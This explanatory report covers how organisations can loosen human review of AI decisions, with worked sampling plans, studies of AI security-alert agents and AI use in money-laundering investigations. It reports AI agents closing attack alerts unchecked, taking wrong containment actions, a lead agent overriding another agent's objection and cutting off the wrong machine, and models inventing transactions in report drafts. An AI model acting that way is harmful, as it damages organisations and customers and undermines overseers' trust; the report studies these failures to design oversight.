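
With *i* = 100 and *f* = 5%, an AI that is 99% accurate has a 36.6% chance of getting 100 cases right in a row. The share of cases reviewed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.366), or about 13%.

| AI's accuracy | Share of cases reviewed | Decisions still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 5.5% | 0.09% |

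The last column assumes that reviewers correct each error they find. The 95% accurate AI ends up with fewer wrong decisions than the 99% accurate one because people review nearly all of its cases. The error rate after review is highest, at 1.5%, when the AI is about 97.5% accurate. A bank that could accept that error rate could therefore use this plan without knowing how accurate its AI was, as long as the AI's accuracy stayed the same and the reviewers were perfect.

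The plan is strict about single errors. At 99.9% accuracy, full review returns about once every 20,000 cases and lasts for 105 cases on average, which adds little work. At 99%, it returns about once every 2,000 cases and lasts for 173 on average. If most of the errors are trivial, the organisation could return to full review only when a second error appears within the next 100 reviewed cases, but it would take longer to notice a real decline in accuracy.

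### When reviewers miss the errors

Dodge's plan responds to the errors that reviewers find. If they catch only a share *d* of the AI's errors, the plan behaves as if the error rate were *p* × *d*, where *p* is the true rate.

Suppose the AI is 95% accurate and reviewers catch 13.6% of its errors, as Anthropic's testers did. The apparent error rate is then 5% × 13.6%, or 0.68%. Compared with a plan in which reviewers catch every error, the chance of 100 apparently correct cases in a row rises from 0.6% to 51%, and the share of decisions reviewed falls from 90% to about 9%. The plan removes almost none of the errors, leaving 4.9% of all decisions wrong, but the AI appears 99.3% accurate in the plan's records.

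Poor reviewers also delay the response when an AI gets worse. Suppose its error rate jumps to 5% while reviewers are checking a 5% sample of cases. Perfect reviewers would find the first error after an average of 400 cases, by which time the AI would have made about 20 errors. Reviewers who catch only 13.6% of errors would find the first after about 2,900 cases and nearly 150 errors. At a bank with 1,000 alerts a day, perfect reviewers would take less than half a day and the weaker reviewers about three days.

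Requiring a longer run of correct cases doesn't solve the problem. If the organisation required 735 correct cases in a row instead of 100, reviewers would again look at about 89% of the cases, but they would still miss most of the errors, and 4.4% of decisions would remain wrong.

Raising the catch rate is better, and sampling makes that easier. Five per cent of 1,000 daily alerts is only 50, so the five analysts described earlier would have up to 48 minutes for each one instead of 2.4. The bank could use part of that time to check original records or have two people judge each case separately. It can then use seeded errors to test whether the longer reviews catch more.

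Wrongful overrides have the opposite effect, keeping more cases under review than necessary. If reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of correct decisions, and each reversal counts as an error, the plan would keep 28% of cases under review even if the AI made no mistakes. The bank should return to full review as soon as a reviewer reports an error, then have someone else investigate. If the AI was right, sampling can resume.

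### What should bring full review back

Dodge's plan has one trigger, an error in the sample. An organisation needs others too, because reviewers can miss errors and a random sample may take days to include one. It should write these triggers down before it loosens approval, since managers who have come to depend on the savings may be slow to admit that something has changed.

| Trigger | How the organisation can notice | What should return to full review |
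|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or tools | The vendor gives notice, or saved test cases produce different answers | Everything the change could affect, until the new version passes the original test |
| Changed cases | The base rate, the escalation rate or the mix of customers leaves its usual range | The new or growing kind of case |
| Serious error | A complaint, a sampled case or an investigation reveals it | All similar cases, on the same day |
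| Failed seeded-error test | Reviewers stop fewer planted errors than the agreed minimum | Cases that depended on those reviewers, with better reviewing |

A new version should trigger a test even when it is better overall. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Claude Code's automated check for Anthropic by attacking it, and Anthropic then strengthened the check. On a separate set of attacks, the new version stopped about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had stopped. An organisation that looked only at the overall improvement would not have noticed the new weaknesses.

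Changes in the cases themselves are harder to notice because nobody announces them. Suppose a bank's AI normally sends 30% of alerts to analysts, and the share rises to 40% in a week. The AI may be responding sensibly to unfamiliar cases, but the rise is a good reason to check the alerts it still closes on its own. A fall to 20% is just as good a reason, since the AI may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

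A serious error should prompt a search of past decisions as well as a review of new ones. If reviewers check a random 10% of cases and find one error of a particular kind, the best estimate is that there were about ten in total, and that the other nine have already taken effect. The organisation also has to define "serious" in advance, perhaps with a scale of harm like the one Anthropic used. Otherwise people will argue about the definition while the AI keeps making decisions.

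A seeded-error test needs a pass mark that allows for chance. Suppose reviewers normally catch 60% of errors, and the bank plants 50 each month. The bank could count 23 or fewer catches as a failure. Reviewers still catching 60% would then fail about 3% of the time, while reviewers whose catch rate had fallen to 40% would fail about 84% of the time.

If reviewers fail a test, the organisation should give them more time or better evidence, bring in other people, or limit what the AI can do until the reviewers pass. Giving the same reviewers more cases won't restore protection. The organisation should also distrust sampling results since the last successful test, because a clean sample may only mean that reviewers had stopped noticing errors.

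Restoring review should be easier than removing it. Utah's requirement for written approval makes sense when a pilot moves forward, but a manager who suspects a problem should be able to restore review without calling a meeting. If the manager is wrong, the organisation loses a few days of reviewers' time. It should record these false alarms and change any trigger that produces too many, instead of letting people ignore it.

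### Keeping people who can do the work

An organisation can restore full review only if it still has enough reviewers. If a proper check takes ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 alerts a day requires about 21 analysts, but reviewing a 5% sample requires only about one. If a bank had kept two analysts when full review returned, they could check 96 alerts a day, and the other 904 would join the queue.

The queue could last a long time. If the AI's accuracy fell to 95% and stayed there, even perfect reviewers would need to check about 3,360 cases on average before the AI got 100 right in a row. This would take 21 analysts less than four days, but it would take two analysts 35 days. Managers would face great pressure to abandon the rule long before then.

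Some organisations already have people who could go back to reviewing the AI's decisions. In its proposal to Utah, Doctronic reported that its network included more than 100 physicians in the state, who see patients by video. It could plausibly ask them to review renewals again, and a patient could book a visit instead. A clinic that uses IDx-DR because there are no eye specialists nearby doesn't have this option. If it stopped trusting the AI, it would have to refer all its patients to distant specialists, and many might never go.

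A bank without a reserve of reviewers could train staff from related jobs, such as customer service or audit, to review alerts, and agree in advance how quickly they could switch to that work. It could also restore review only for the alerts with the largest possible losses, and hold the other flagged payments for an hour to give customers time to object. This would be weaker than full review, but better than letting alerts go unread.

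The reserve must also be able to do the work. People may lose the skill to find errors if they rarely practise. Former analysts may remember how the AI failed two years ago but not know about its newer mistakes or what criminals are doing now.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, treat this as a condition for giving AI more authority. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, aviation and defence, and proposed eight things to assess in an organisation that builds software with AI. One is whether its workforce can keep the skills it needs. They suggest that trouble arises when the AI's authority grows faster than the arrangements that support it, but this is a hypothesis drawn from the interviews, and they leave testing it to later research.

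An organisation can test its readiness with a drill. Every few months, with little warning, a bank could send its reserve reviewers 100 ordinary alerts seeded with errors. It would measure how soon they start, how many alerts they finish in a day, and what share of the errors they catch. At ten minutes per alert, the drill takes about 17 hours of work.

If the reserve fails the drill, the bank should count it as unavailable until its members have had more training. In the meantime, the bank should either keep enough cases under regular review to maintain a capable team, or limit the AI to decisions that the bank could tolerate delaying or reversing if reviewers had to take over.

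## Security investigations: searching, closing alerts and containing attacks

Companies use security software that monitors their computers and raises an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts have harmless causes, such as an employee logging in from a hotel or a nightly backup sending a lot of encrypted data. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) states that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction come from confirmed break-ins.

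An analyst who takes an alert first searches the logs, the records computers keep of logins, connections and commands. The analyst then closes the alert or passes it to a more senior colleague. If the attack is real, the team contains it, for example by cutting a machine off from the network or disabling a stolen account.

An AI agent can search, close alerts and contain attacks, but a company should treat these as three separate permissions because mistakes in each have different effects.

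| Permission | What a mistake does | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Search records | Wastes effort, or shows the agent private data | Anyone who checks the list of searches |
| Close an alert | Leaves an attacker free to continue | Possibly nobody |
| Contain an attack | Stops legitimate work | The people who can't work, usually within minutes |

### Searching records

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built an agent that investigates an alert in four steps:

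1. A fixed query summarises the network records around the time of the alert.
2. An AI model chooses from four prepared queries, may write one of its own, and picks keywords to look for in the other logs.
3. The model summarises the results.
4. The model judges the alert malicious, harmless or uncertain, or asks for one more round of searching.

The agent was significantly more accurate than the same model without these steps. It also had few ways to do damage because it could only read records.

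Searches like these shouldn't need approval, because they change nothing and there are too many for people to check. The best agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested made an average of 4.3 searches per alert, so a team with 10,000 alerts a day would have to approve 43,000 searches.

The main risk is that the agent has access to too much data. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One had found that a misconfigured Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, gave access to every employee's salary. The company should therefore give the agent a read-only account that covers security logs but not personnel files, record every search, and have someone check a sample afterwards.

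### Why a wrongly closed alert may never come back

When an agent closes an alert, the alert leaves the queue and nobody has a reason to look at it again. Because of the verification bias described earlier, the team may learn about a missed attack only when the attacker does something visible, such as encrypting the company's files.

Closing an alert by mistake doesn't always mean missing the attack, because one attack can raise several alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested AI models on a simulated company of 200 people with a network modelled on Google's published designs. In one set of tests, Google's Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks still had another alert open. A security team should therefore count the attacks left with no open alert as well as the alerts closed by mistake.

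### A 93% accurate agent that missed two in five

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH from four days of recorded network activity that included an attack. It contains 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The agent starts with one alert and must find the rest of the evidence itself.

The researchers tested five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. The simplest ran up to three searches and gave a verdict. The others searched for longer, took a majority vote over three investigations, or reviewed their own verdicts. The table also includes AIDA, a design they built after studying the mistakes the other five made.

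| | Attack alerts closed | Harmless alerts sent to people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing everything unread | 225 of 225 | 0 | 82.0% |
| Worst of the five designs | 158 of 225 | 69 | 81.8% |
| Best of the five designs | 91 of 225 | 1 | 92.6% |
| AIDA | 7 of 225 | 12 | 98.5% |

The best of the five designs was about 93% accurate but closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Its accuracy looks high because 82% of the alerts were harmless and it got nearly all of those right. The worst design was slightly less accurate than closing every alert unread would have been. AIDA was only six percentage points more accurate than the best of the five, but it closed 7 attack alerts, while that design closed 91.

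Among the five designs, using more computing did not lead to better results. The simplest design performed best and processed the least text, less than a sixth of what the worst design processed.

### An empty search is not evidence of safety

The agents often closed an alert because their searches had found nothing. One design, ReAct, which uses each result to choose its next step, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did.

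An empty search can mean that nothing happened or that the agent looked at the wrong machine, hour or name. Across the five designs, the agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those closures (18%) were wrong. Attacks also made up 18% of all the alerts, so closing an alert after finding nothing was no more reliable than closing one at random.

Searches that returned no results preceded only about a third of the missed attacks. Some agents also changed correct verdicts to wrong ones. One design that reviewed its own work corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79, and another corrected 25 but introduced 132. The first design usually changed its verdict without finding new evidence.

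The agents also put about as much effort into closing an alert as into passing it on. A careful analyst would search harder before closing one, because a senior colleague will check an alert that is passed on but probably not one that is closed.

### What AIDA changed

In AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second agent sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for errors or gaps. A third agent, the judge, makes the final decision or orders more searches. The judge closes an alert only if there is good reason to believe it is harmless or the investigation is sufficiently complete. AIDA made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before passing one on.

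The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Since 18% of all alerts came from the attack, few of those it sent to people were false alarms. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took about 13 seconds to process.

The independent challenge seems to have reduced false alarms without helping AIDA catch more of the attack. On a subset of 300 alerts, including 54 from the attack, AIDA's first agent working alone caught 50 of the attack alerts, the same number as the full team, but raised five false alarms compared with the team's one. In the main test, the judge reversed 31 verdicts, each time stopping a harmless alert from going to an analyst.

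The challenge therefore seems to reduce false alarms. The fall in missed attacks probably comes from the first agent's instructions and the way AIDA records its searches. The instructions describe closing an alert as the more serious decision and include a warning that finding nothing doesn't mean the alert is harmless. A company could try similar instructions and search records with its existing agent before paying for three, since the first agent alone processed less than a fifth as much text as the full team.

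The 3.1% figure also mostly reflects how AIDA handled two kinds of automated website scanning, which produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The alerts are therefore far from 225 independent cases. AIDA missed three of the 220 scanning alerts and four of the other five, including one of the two about someone gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but an intruder with administrator rights is much more dangerous than a website scan.

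The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario. When they tested AIDA unchanged on a different scenario, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as 22%.

### Results with newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the five designs might do better with a current model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on alerts that came with the relevant network recording. The model caught all 50 attacks and cleared 46 of 50 harmless alerts. On a second set, it caught four of five attacks and cleared 27 of 30 harmless alerts. But the task was easier than ALERT-BENCH because the agent didn't have to work out where to look.

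Models from mid-2026 still had trouble looking in the right place. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, copies of the disks of ten hacked computers. The models reliably found problems that an alert had pointed to, but struggled with intrusions that had raised no alert. On average, they scored 75% for finding the intrusion and 59% for finding the ways the attacker had set up to get back in.

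In Canale's November 2026 simulation, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3 when it could close any alert. But it left no open alert for 12 (31%) of the 39 attacks the detection software had found.

Canale then restricted which alerts Gemini could close. Rare, severe warnings and alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and Gemini could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached an analyst regardless of Gemini's decisions, and Gemini missed none of the other 25. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decisions. Across all six simulations, it missed 4 of 48 such attacks, or 8%, with about six false alarms a day.

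The limits weren't solely responsible for the good results, because Canale had also improved the detection software that supplied the alerts. The confidence requirement is the weakest part of the arrangement. Canale's own small models, trained to do the same job, gave every answer a confidence of 90%, so the requirement didn't restrict them.

Limits on closing alerts also do nothing about attacks that never raise one. In Canale's first three simulations, the system detected 88% of the kinds of attacks its rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of attacks of other kinds. A company may therefore gain more from better detection than from a stricter approval rule. These percentages are only a rough guide, because they come from one researcher's simulations, with far more attacks than a real company of 200 people would see.

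### What practitioners worry about

Thurner and colleagues interviewed people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, above invented facts and data leaks. A security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks", where the ghosts were the false alarms that used to be the main complaint.

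One manager expected over-reliance to develop through habit. Because the tool works, busy analysts would skip checks repeatedly until the AI was making decisions nobody had agreed to hand over. A few practitioners admitted they didn't always verify the AI's answers. Some also thought only experts could reliably spot its mistakes, which is a concern because others found it most useful for junior staff.

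Most of the practitioners wanted AI to assist analysts rather than decide, and a majority wanted it to err on the side of false alarms. Erring that way is reasonable for a single alert, but too many false alarms also cause analysts to miss attacks. The manager who expected checks to lapse through habit also described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. A list of scheduled backups would fix that without making the model less cautious about real thefts.

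The interviews cover how practitioners use and view these tools, but don't measure how often the tools are wrong. The practitioners were volunteers with an interest in AI, mostly from western Europe, and some spoke before the current models existed. Thurner and colleagues also cite a study by Singh and others, which examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one security centre asked an AI over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at, and rarely used the AI for high-stakes decisions.

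The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said it already used AI to handle "impossible traveler" alerts, where one account logs in from two distant places within too short a time. These alerts are a sensible place to start because the agent can check a specific explanation, such as whether the employee was using a company network that made them appear to be elsewhere.

### A rule for closing alerts

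Whether people should approve every closure depends heavily on the agent's miss rate. Suppose that 10 alerts in 10,000 come from attacks, that analysts spend ten minutes on each closure and catch 60% of the wrong ones, and that the agents perform as they did on ALERT-BENCH.

| | Attack alerts wrongly closed | Analysts' hours | Hours per attack alert caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five designs | 4.0 | 1,660 | 690 |
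| AIDA | 0.3 | 1,650 | 8,800 |

At $60 an hour, catching one attack alert would cost about $41,000 with the weaker agent and $530,000 with AIDA. A serious break-in could cost more than either. But with AIDA, only about one in 32,000 closures that analysts review would be wrong, so they would probably catch far fewer than 60% of the wrong ones. The team would do better to spend those hours on fewer, more thorough investigations.

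A company should start by requiring approval for every closure, then drop the requirement for one kind of alert at a time. Successful email logins are one candidate, since they made up 433 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH and none of the attack alerts. The company would first have to test the agent on stolen passwords, because an attacker with a stolen password also logs in successfully.

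Even for a kind of alert that has passed its test, the agent should close an alert alone only if:

- it has found a specific harmless explanation, such as an approved maintenance job
- its searches worked, which it can check by also searching for something that must be there, such as the machine's routine activity
- the alert doesn't concern an administrator's account or a critical server
- no other alert is open for the same machine or account.

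All other alerts should go to an analyst, including those that the agent calls uncertain.

Checking a random sample of closures won't reveal many missed attacks. If one closure in 10,000 is wrong and the team checks 100 of 10,000 each day, it will find a wrong one about every 100 days. Staged attacks work better as a test, and many companies already employ testers, known as a red team, to attack their own systems. These attacks can serve as seeded errors. Suppose the software detects 59 varied staged attacks and the agent leaves at least one alert open for each. The company can then be 95% confident that the agent will miss fewer than 5% of detected attacks of those kinds.

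### The case for containing attacks quickly

An attack can continue while an approver reads the evidence. Someone who has stolen one password may use it to reach other machines within minutes, and the approver may be asleep. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock an account locked by mistake the next day. Another analyst thought automated action was too risky.

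Canale used a simulation to compare automatic containment with human review of every alert. Automatic containment stopped attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for human review, and needed 6 reviews a day instead of 76. But it contained only 17 attacks, while human review contained 32. About two of the 16 automatic containment actions a day hit harmless activity.

Automatic containment presumably stopped the clearer attacks, so the two times aren't directly comparable. A company can combine the approaches by letting the agent act at once on clear cases and having people review the rest.

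### The case for restraint

An agent may find the right target but also act against the wrong ones. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated attacks each. The attacks began with a deceptive email and progressed towards data theft, and the models could cut off machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat.

| Model | Attacks in which it took any containment action | Attacks in which it took a wrong one | Share of the attacks it acted on with a wrong action |
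|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

When Sonnet 4.5 acted, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to hit something harmless, as the last column shows. This suggests that it avoided mistakes mostly by acting less often, which also left more attacks uncontained. Barnes instead describes it as better calibrated, because it investigated for longer and took wrong actions in fewer attacks.

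All four models took roughly 0.4 wrong actions for each correct one, so about seven in ten actions were probably correct. That accuracy might be good enough for resetting passwords, but it would be far too low for shutting down servers.

The models could have done better by fetching trusted evidence about the target before every containment action, but they did so only 38% to 54% of the time. Software could enforce this check by refusing to cut off a machine until the agent has retrieved a trusted record that names that machine.

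OpenSec tested each model on only 40 attacks, so Sonnet's 45% could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%. The models are now about a year old, and the test has no human comparison. Newer models may show more restraint, but a company should measure that separately from their ability to find attacks, because all four models could find attacks but showed little restraint.

A second agent helps only if it can stop the action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test in which the lead agent cut off the wrong one of two similarly named machines. Another agent named the right machine and objected, but the lead agent told it to note the disagreement and kept the original target. The company should make an objection like this block the action until a person has looked at it.

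### A rule for containing attacks

To decide whether an agent may act before a person approves, a company can compare the damage from waiting with the damage from a mistake. Let *q* be the chance that the target really is under attack, *W* the extra damage an attack would do while the agent waits for approval, and *M* the cost of a wrong containment until somebody reverses it. If the approver would have made the right decision, acting at once saves *q* × *W* on average and costs (1 − *q*) × *M*. The agent should therefore act at once when

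*q* > *M* / (*M* + *W*)

Suppose that cutting off an employee's laptop by mistake costs $100 in lost work, while waiting would let an attacker do another $5,000 of damage. The agent should act if the chance of an attack is above 2%. For a payment server, a mistake might cost $200,000 and waiting $20,000, so the agent would need to be right 91% of the time. In Canale's simulation, 14 of 16 automatic actions (87.5%) were right, which would be enough for the laptop but not the server.

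The formula treats each action separately, so it can understate the harm of many actions together. At a threshold of 2%, an agent could cut off 49 harmless laptops for each one under attack. Cutting off 200 at once would close an office, and someone trying to disrupt the company might try to provoke that. The company should therefore limit how many machines and accounts the agent can contain in an hour before it needs approval to continue.

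Within that limit, the agent can cut off a single laptop or lock an ordinary account by itself if it has trusted evidence about that target. It should immediately alert a person, who should review the action within the hour. Because the person monitors the action rather than approving it beforehand, this is safe only if somebody is available to reverse a mistake, including at night.

Agents should need prior approval for containment that affects servers, administrator accounts or connections to business partners. The approver needs more than the agent's conclusion. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that an agent explain how containment would affect data security, system availability and business operations, cite log records as evidence, and predict what will happen if nobody acts. An approver can read this explanation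 in a few minutes, and a company that uses agents for containment needs someone on call to review it.

The law may require more human involvement for some accounts. Locking an employee's account for an hour is unlikely to count as a significant decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but permanently deactivating a driver's account, as Uber did, may count because it can take away the driver's income.

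A person should also approve reconnecting a machine, even if the agent was allowed to disconnect it without approval. The models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to make the obvious first repair and leave the rest unfinished, and GPT-5.5 scored 34.7 percentage points lower on planning repairs than on finding problems. If an agent reconnects a machine while the attacker still has a way back in, the mistake is as hard to notice as a wrongly closed alert.

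## Fraud and money-laundering investigations

Banks investigate alerts much as security teams do, but every alert concerns a customer, so a wrong decision can leave an innocent person without their money.

### From an alert to a report

A bank's monitoring software raises an alert when a customer's transactions match a suspicious pattern, such as several cash deposits of just under $10,000. US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting deposits to avoid that report is called structuring and is illegal.

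An analyst closes the alert if there is an innocent explanation and otherwise opens a case. An investigator then examines the customer's other accounts, past alerts and line of business. If the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime involving at least $5,000, it generally has to send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank has 30 days to file the report after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, according to guidance from FinCEN (2025) and the bank supervisors.

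Few customers are criminals, so even a low false alarm rate produces more false alerts than real ones. A shop that deposits $9,500 of takings every Friday looks a lot like a launderer, and the bank can't exclude such deposits without also missing people who deliberately keep theirs below the reporting threshold.

An AI could close alerts, file reports or act against customers, and a mistake in each harms different people.

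| Decision | Whom a mistake harms | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | Victims of the crime | Possibly nobody |
| File a SAR | A customer whose details go to the government, and officials who waste time on them | Rarely the customer, because the bank must keep the SAR secret |
| Freeze an account or demand money back | The customer or claimant | That person, if the notice arrives |

A bank can still question a customer without revealing a suspicious activity report (SAR). Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarises a September statement from US regulators that banks may ask about the source of funds or the purpose of a payment, and may tell a customer that a restriction relates to suspected fraud. An investigator can therefore hear the customer's explanation before freezing an account.

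### What AMLBench measured

The best public test of AI in these investigations, *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), covers one part of the work, tracing stolen money. It uses 24 real cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025, with about 5 million transfers on the public Ethereum blockchain. An AI agent starts with a few known transfers, searches the records for others, and lists those it considers part of the case. The researchers compared each list with labels from two earlier studies.

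Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent had an average precision of 80.8%, meaning that about four-fifths of the transfers it listed belonged to the case. Its search results included 84.7% of the relevant transfers, a measure the paper calls "query coverage", but its final list included only 59.7% of them on average.

The results varied enormously between cases:

| Case | Relevant transfers | Transfers the agent listed | Precision | Share of relevant transfers listed |
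|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 45 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Vulcan Forged | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65.3% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85.2% | 0.4% |
| Average of all 24 | | | 80.8% | 59.7% |

The averages weight every case equally, regardless of size. In each of the three largest cases, the agent found less than 2% of the relevant transfers. Across all 24 cases, it listed about 12,000 of 692,000, or 1.7%. In the largest cases, it stopped before exploring most of the trail. In the BadgerDAO case, every relevant transfer appeared in its search results, but it listed only one of them.

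Some omissions were harmless. In one case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers that it had seen, but 192 of them had moved no money. An investigator could therefore use the agent's list for leads, but shouldn't treat it as complete.

The lists would be a dangerous basis for freezing accounts. Only about 1% of the addresses in the agent's Bitpoint list belonged to the labelled laundering network. The labels may be incomplete, but an exchange that froze every listed address would probably have affected many innocent users.

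AMLBench doesn't show how well an AI would handle a bank's alerts. Every case began with a known theft, so the agent never had to decide whether a crime had happened, and the test couldn't measure how often it would wrongly suspect an innocent customer. The agent could follow money between accounts on a public record, whereas a bank usually can't trace money that goes to another bank. A bank does know its customers' names and jobs, though, and can phone them. The incidents were public, so the model may have read about some of them. The researchers also ran it only once on each case.

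### What banks and consultants report

Independent tests at banks are hard to find. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, reports that AI agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*), but this is the bank's own figure and doesn't measure errors.

KPMG's *Mind the gaps* claims that AI agents eliminate 80% to 90% of false alerts in sanctions screening, where banks compare customers' names with lists of people and firms they are barred from dealing with. The article draws on interviews with 20 compliance leaders, and KPMG sells services to banks that want to use AI this way. The article doesn't report what share of real matches the AI wrongly dismissed. Many false sanctions alerts concern people who share a name with someone on the list, which is easier to check than whether a series of payments has an honest purpose.

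AI can also draft the SAR, but the investigator must then check the draft. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 wrote usable drafts for simple cases but invented transactions and conversations in complex ones. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. Newer models probably do better, but a bank should still measure the total time each report takes, including corrections.

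### Do regulators require a person?

KPMG also writes that "Regulators simply won't accept AI as the final actor on a case disposition," but US regulators' own texts don't support a claim that broad.

The clearest counterexample is OCC's *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A bank had asked whether it could file SARs about structuring from alerts alone, without anyone investigating first. The OCC agreed, under conditions that included a manual investigation if:

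- the customer had been the subject of an earlier SAR
- there were signs of other suspicious activity, such as transfers to high-risk countries
- the same account raised another alert within 90 days
- law enforcement asked for the underlying data.

The bank also had to check a sample of the filed reports and correct any with missing information. The OCC reasoned that software can identify possible structuring from the size and timing of cash deposits, which takes little judgement. Other suspicions depend on whether a payment has a reasonable explanation, so they need a closer look at the facts.

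That letter covered one bank's plan under the OCC's rules and left FinCEN's rules to FinCEN. It is still relevant because the 2025 guidance from FinCEN and the supervisors states that nothing in its answer on structuring should be read to conflict with the letter.

The letter is about filing reports, and the rules on closing alerts are less explicit. The 2025 guidance does not require a bank to document a decision not to file a SAR. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that an official at another supervisor, the FDIC, added that banks needn't look manually for structuring that their automated systems haven't flagged. Software therefore already dismisses most payments without human review, by not raising an alert. Narrowing the alert rules may have much the same effect as letting an AI close the extra alerts, except that a bank using the AI has a record of what it dismissed.

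Newer texts focus on whether the bank's whole programme works. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a rule, proposed in April, that would require independent testing, staff training and a named compliance officer in the United States. When deciding whether to take action against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank used tools such as AI that showed its programme was effective. The full proposal adds that responsible experiments with new technology won't by themselves increase a bank's risk of enforcement. It also gives examples of serious failures, such as monitoring systems that miss large volumes of transactions.

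Banks still lack detailed guidance on AI agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces guidance from three bank supervisors on validating and monitoring models, but the guidance isn't binding and excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank's own governance should determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover, according to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*.

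KPMG's claim is therefore better evidence of what compliance staff expect from examiners than of what US rules require. These texts neither require a person to approve every closure nor expressly permit an AI agent to close every kind of alert. A bank that wants to let an agent close alerts without approval should keep records of the closures, even though it needn't document each decision, because its independent testers will need those records.

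European rules focus more on decisions about the customer. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows automated decisions but requires meaningful human intervention when a firm decides whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. In the UK, a firm's nominated officer must consider internal reports of suspicion and decide whether they are well founded. That duty begins when somebody makes a report, so it doesn't obviously require a person to close every software alert. The general law on automated decisions also applies in both the EU and the UK.

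### When a computer makes the accusation

A Michigan agency used the MiDAS system to automate fraud accusations without first testing their accuracy. The state review mentioned earlier found 93% of the system's findings wrong. It covered 22,427 of the 53,633 claims that MiDAS flagged as fraudulent between October 2013 and August 2015, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

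The agency could demand a penalty of four times the disputed amount and take people's wages and tax refunds, according to testimony published by the Maryland General Assembly. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that there was a $20 million settlement.

In a wider review of more than 62,000 fraud cases that people had not appealed, the state reversed about 44,000 and announced $20.8 million in refunds, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Many people had paid nothing before the state cleared them. Earlier that year, only 13% of reversed cases had led to a refund, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

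Human approval alone would not have prevented most of the harm. According to Government Technology, about 28,000 other findings had involved a person, and their error rate was lower but still significant. If the wider review included the 22,427 findings from the first review, the state also reversed about 58% of the remaining findings.

The rules seem to have caused much of the harm. Claimants who sued alleged that MiDAS spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other seven. MiDAS would count $500 in wages for every week, so the person would appear to have worked while claiming. The lawsuit also alleged that the agency treated people as fraudulent if they didn't answer its questionnaire.

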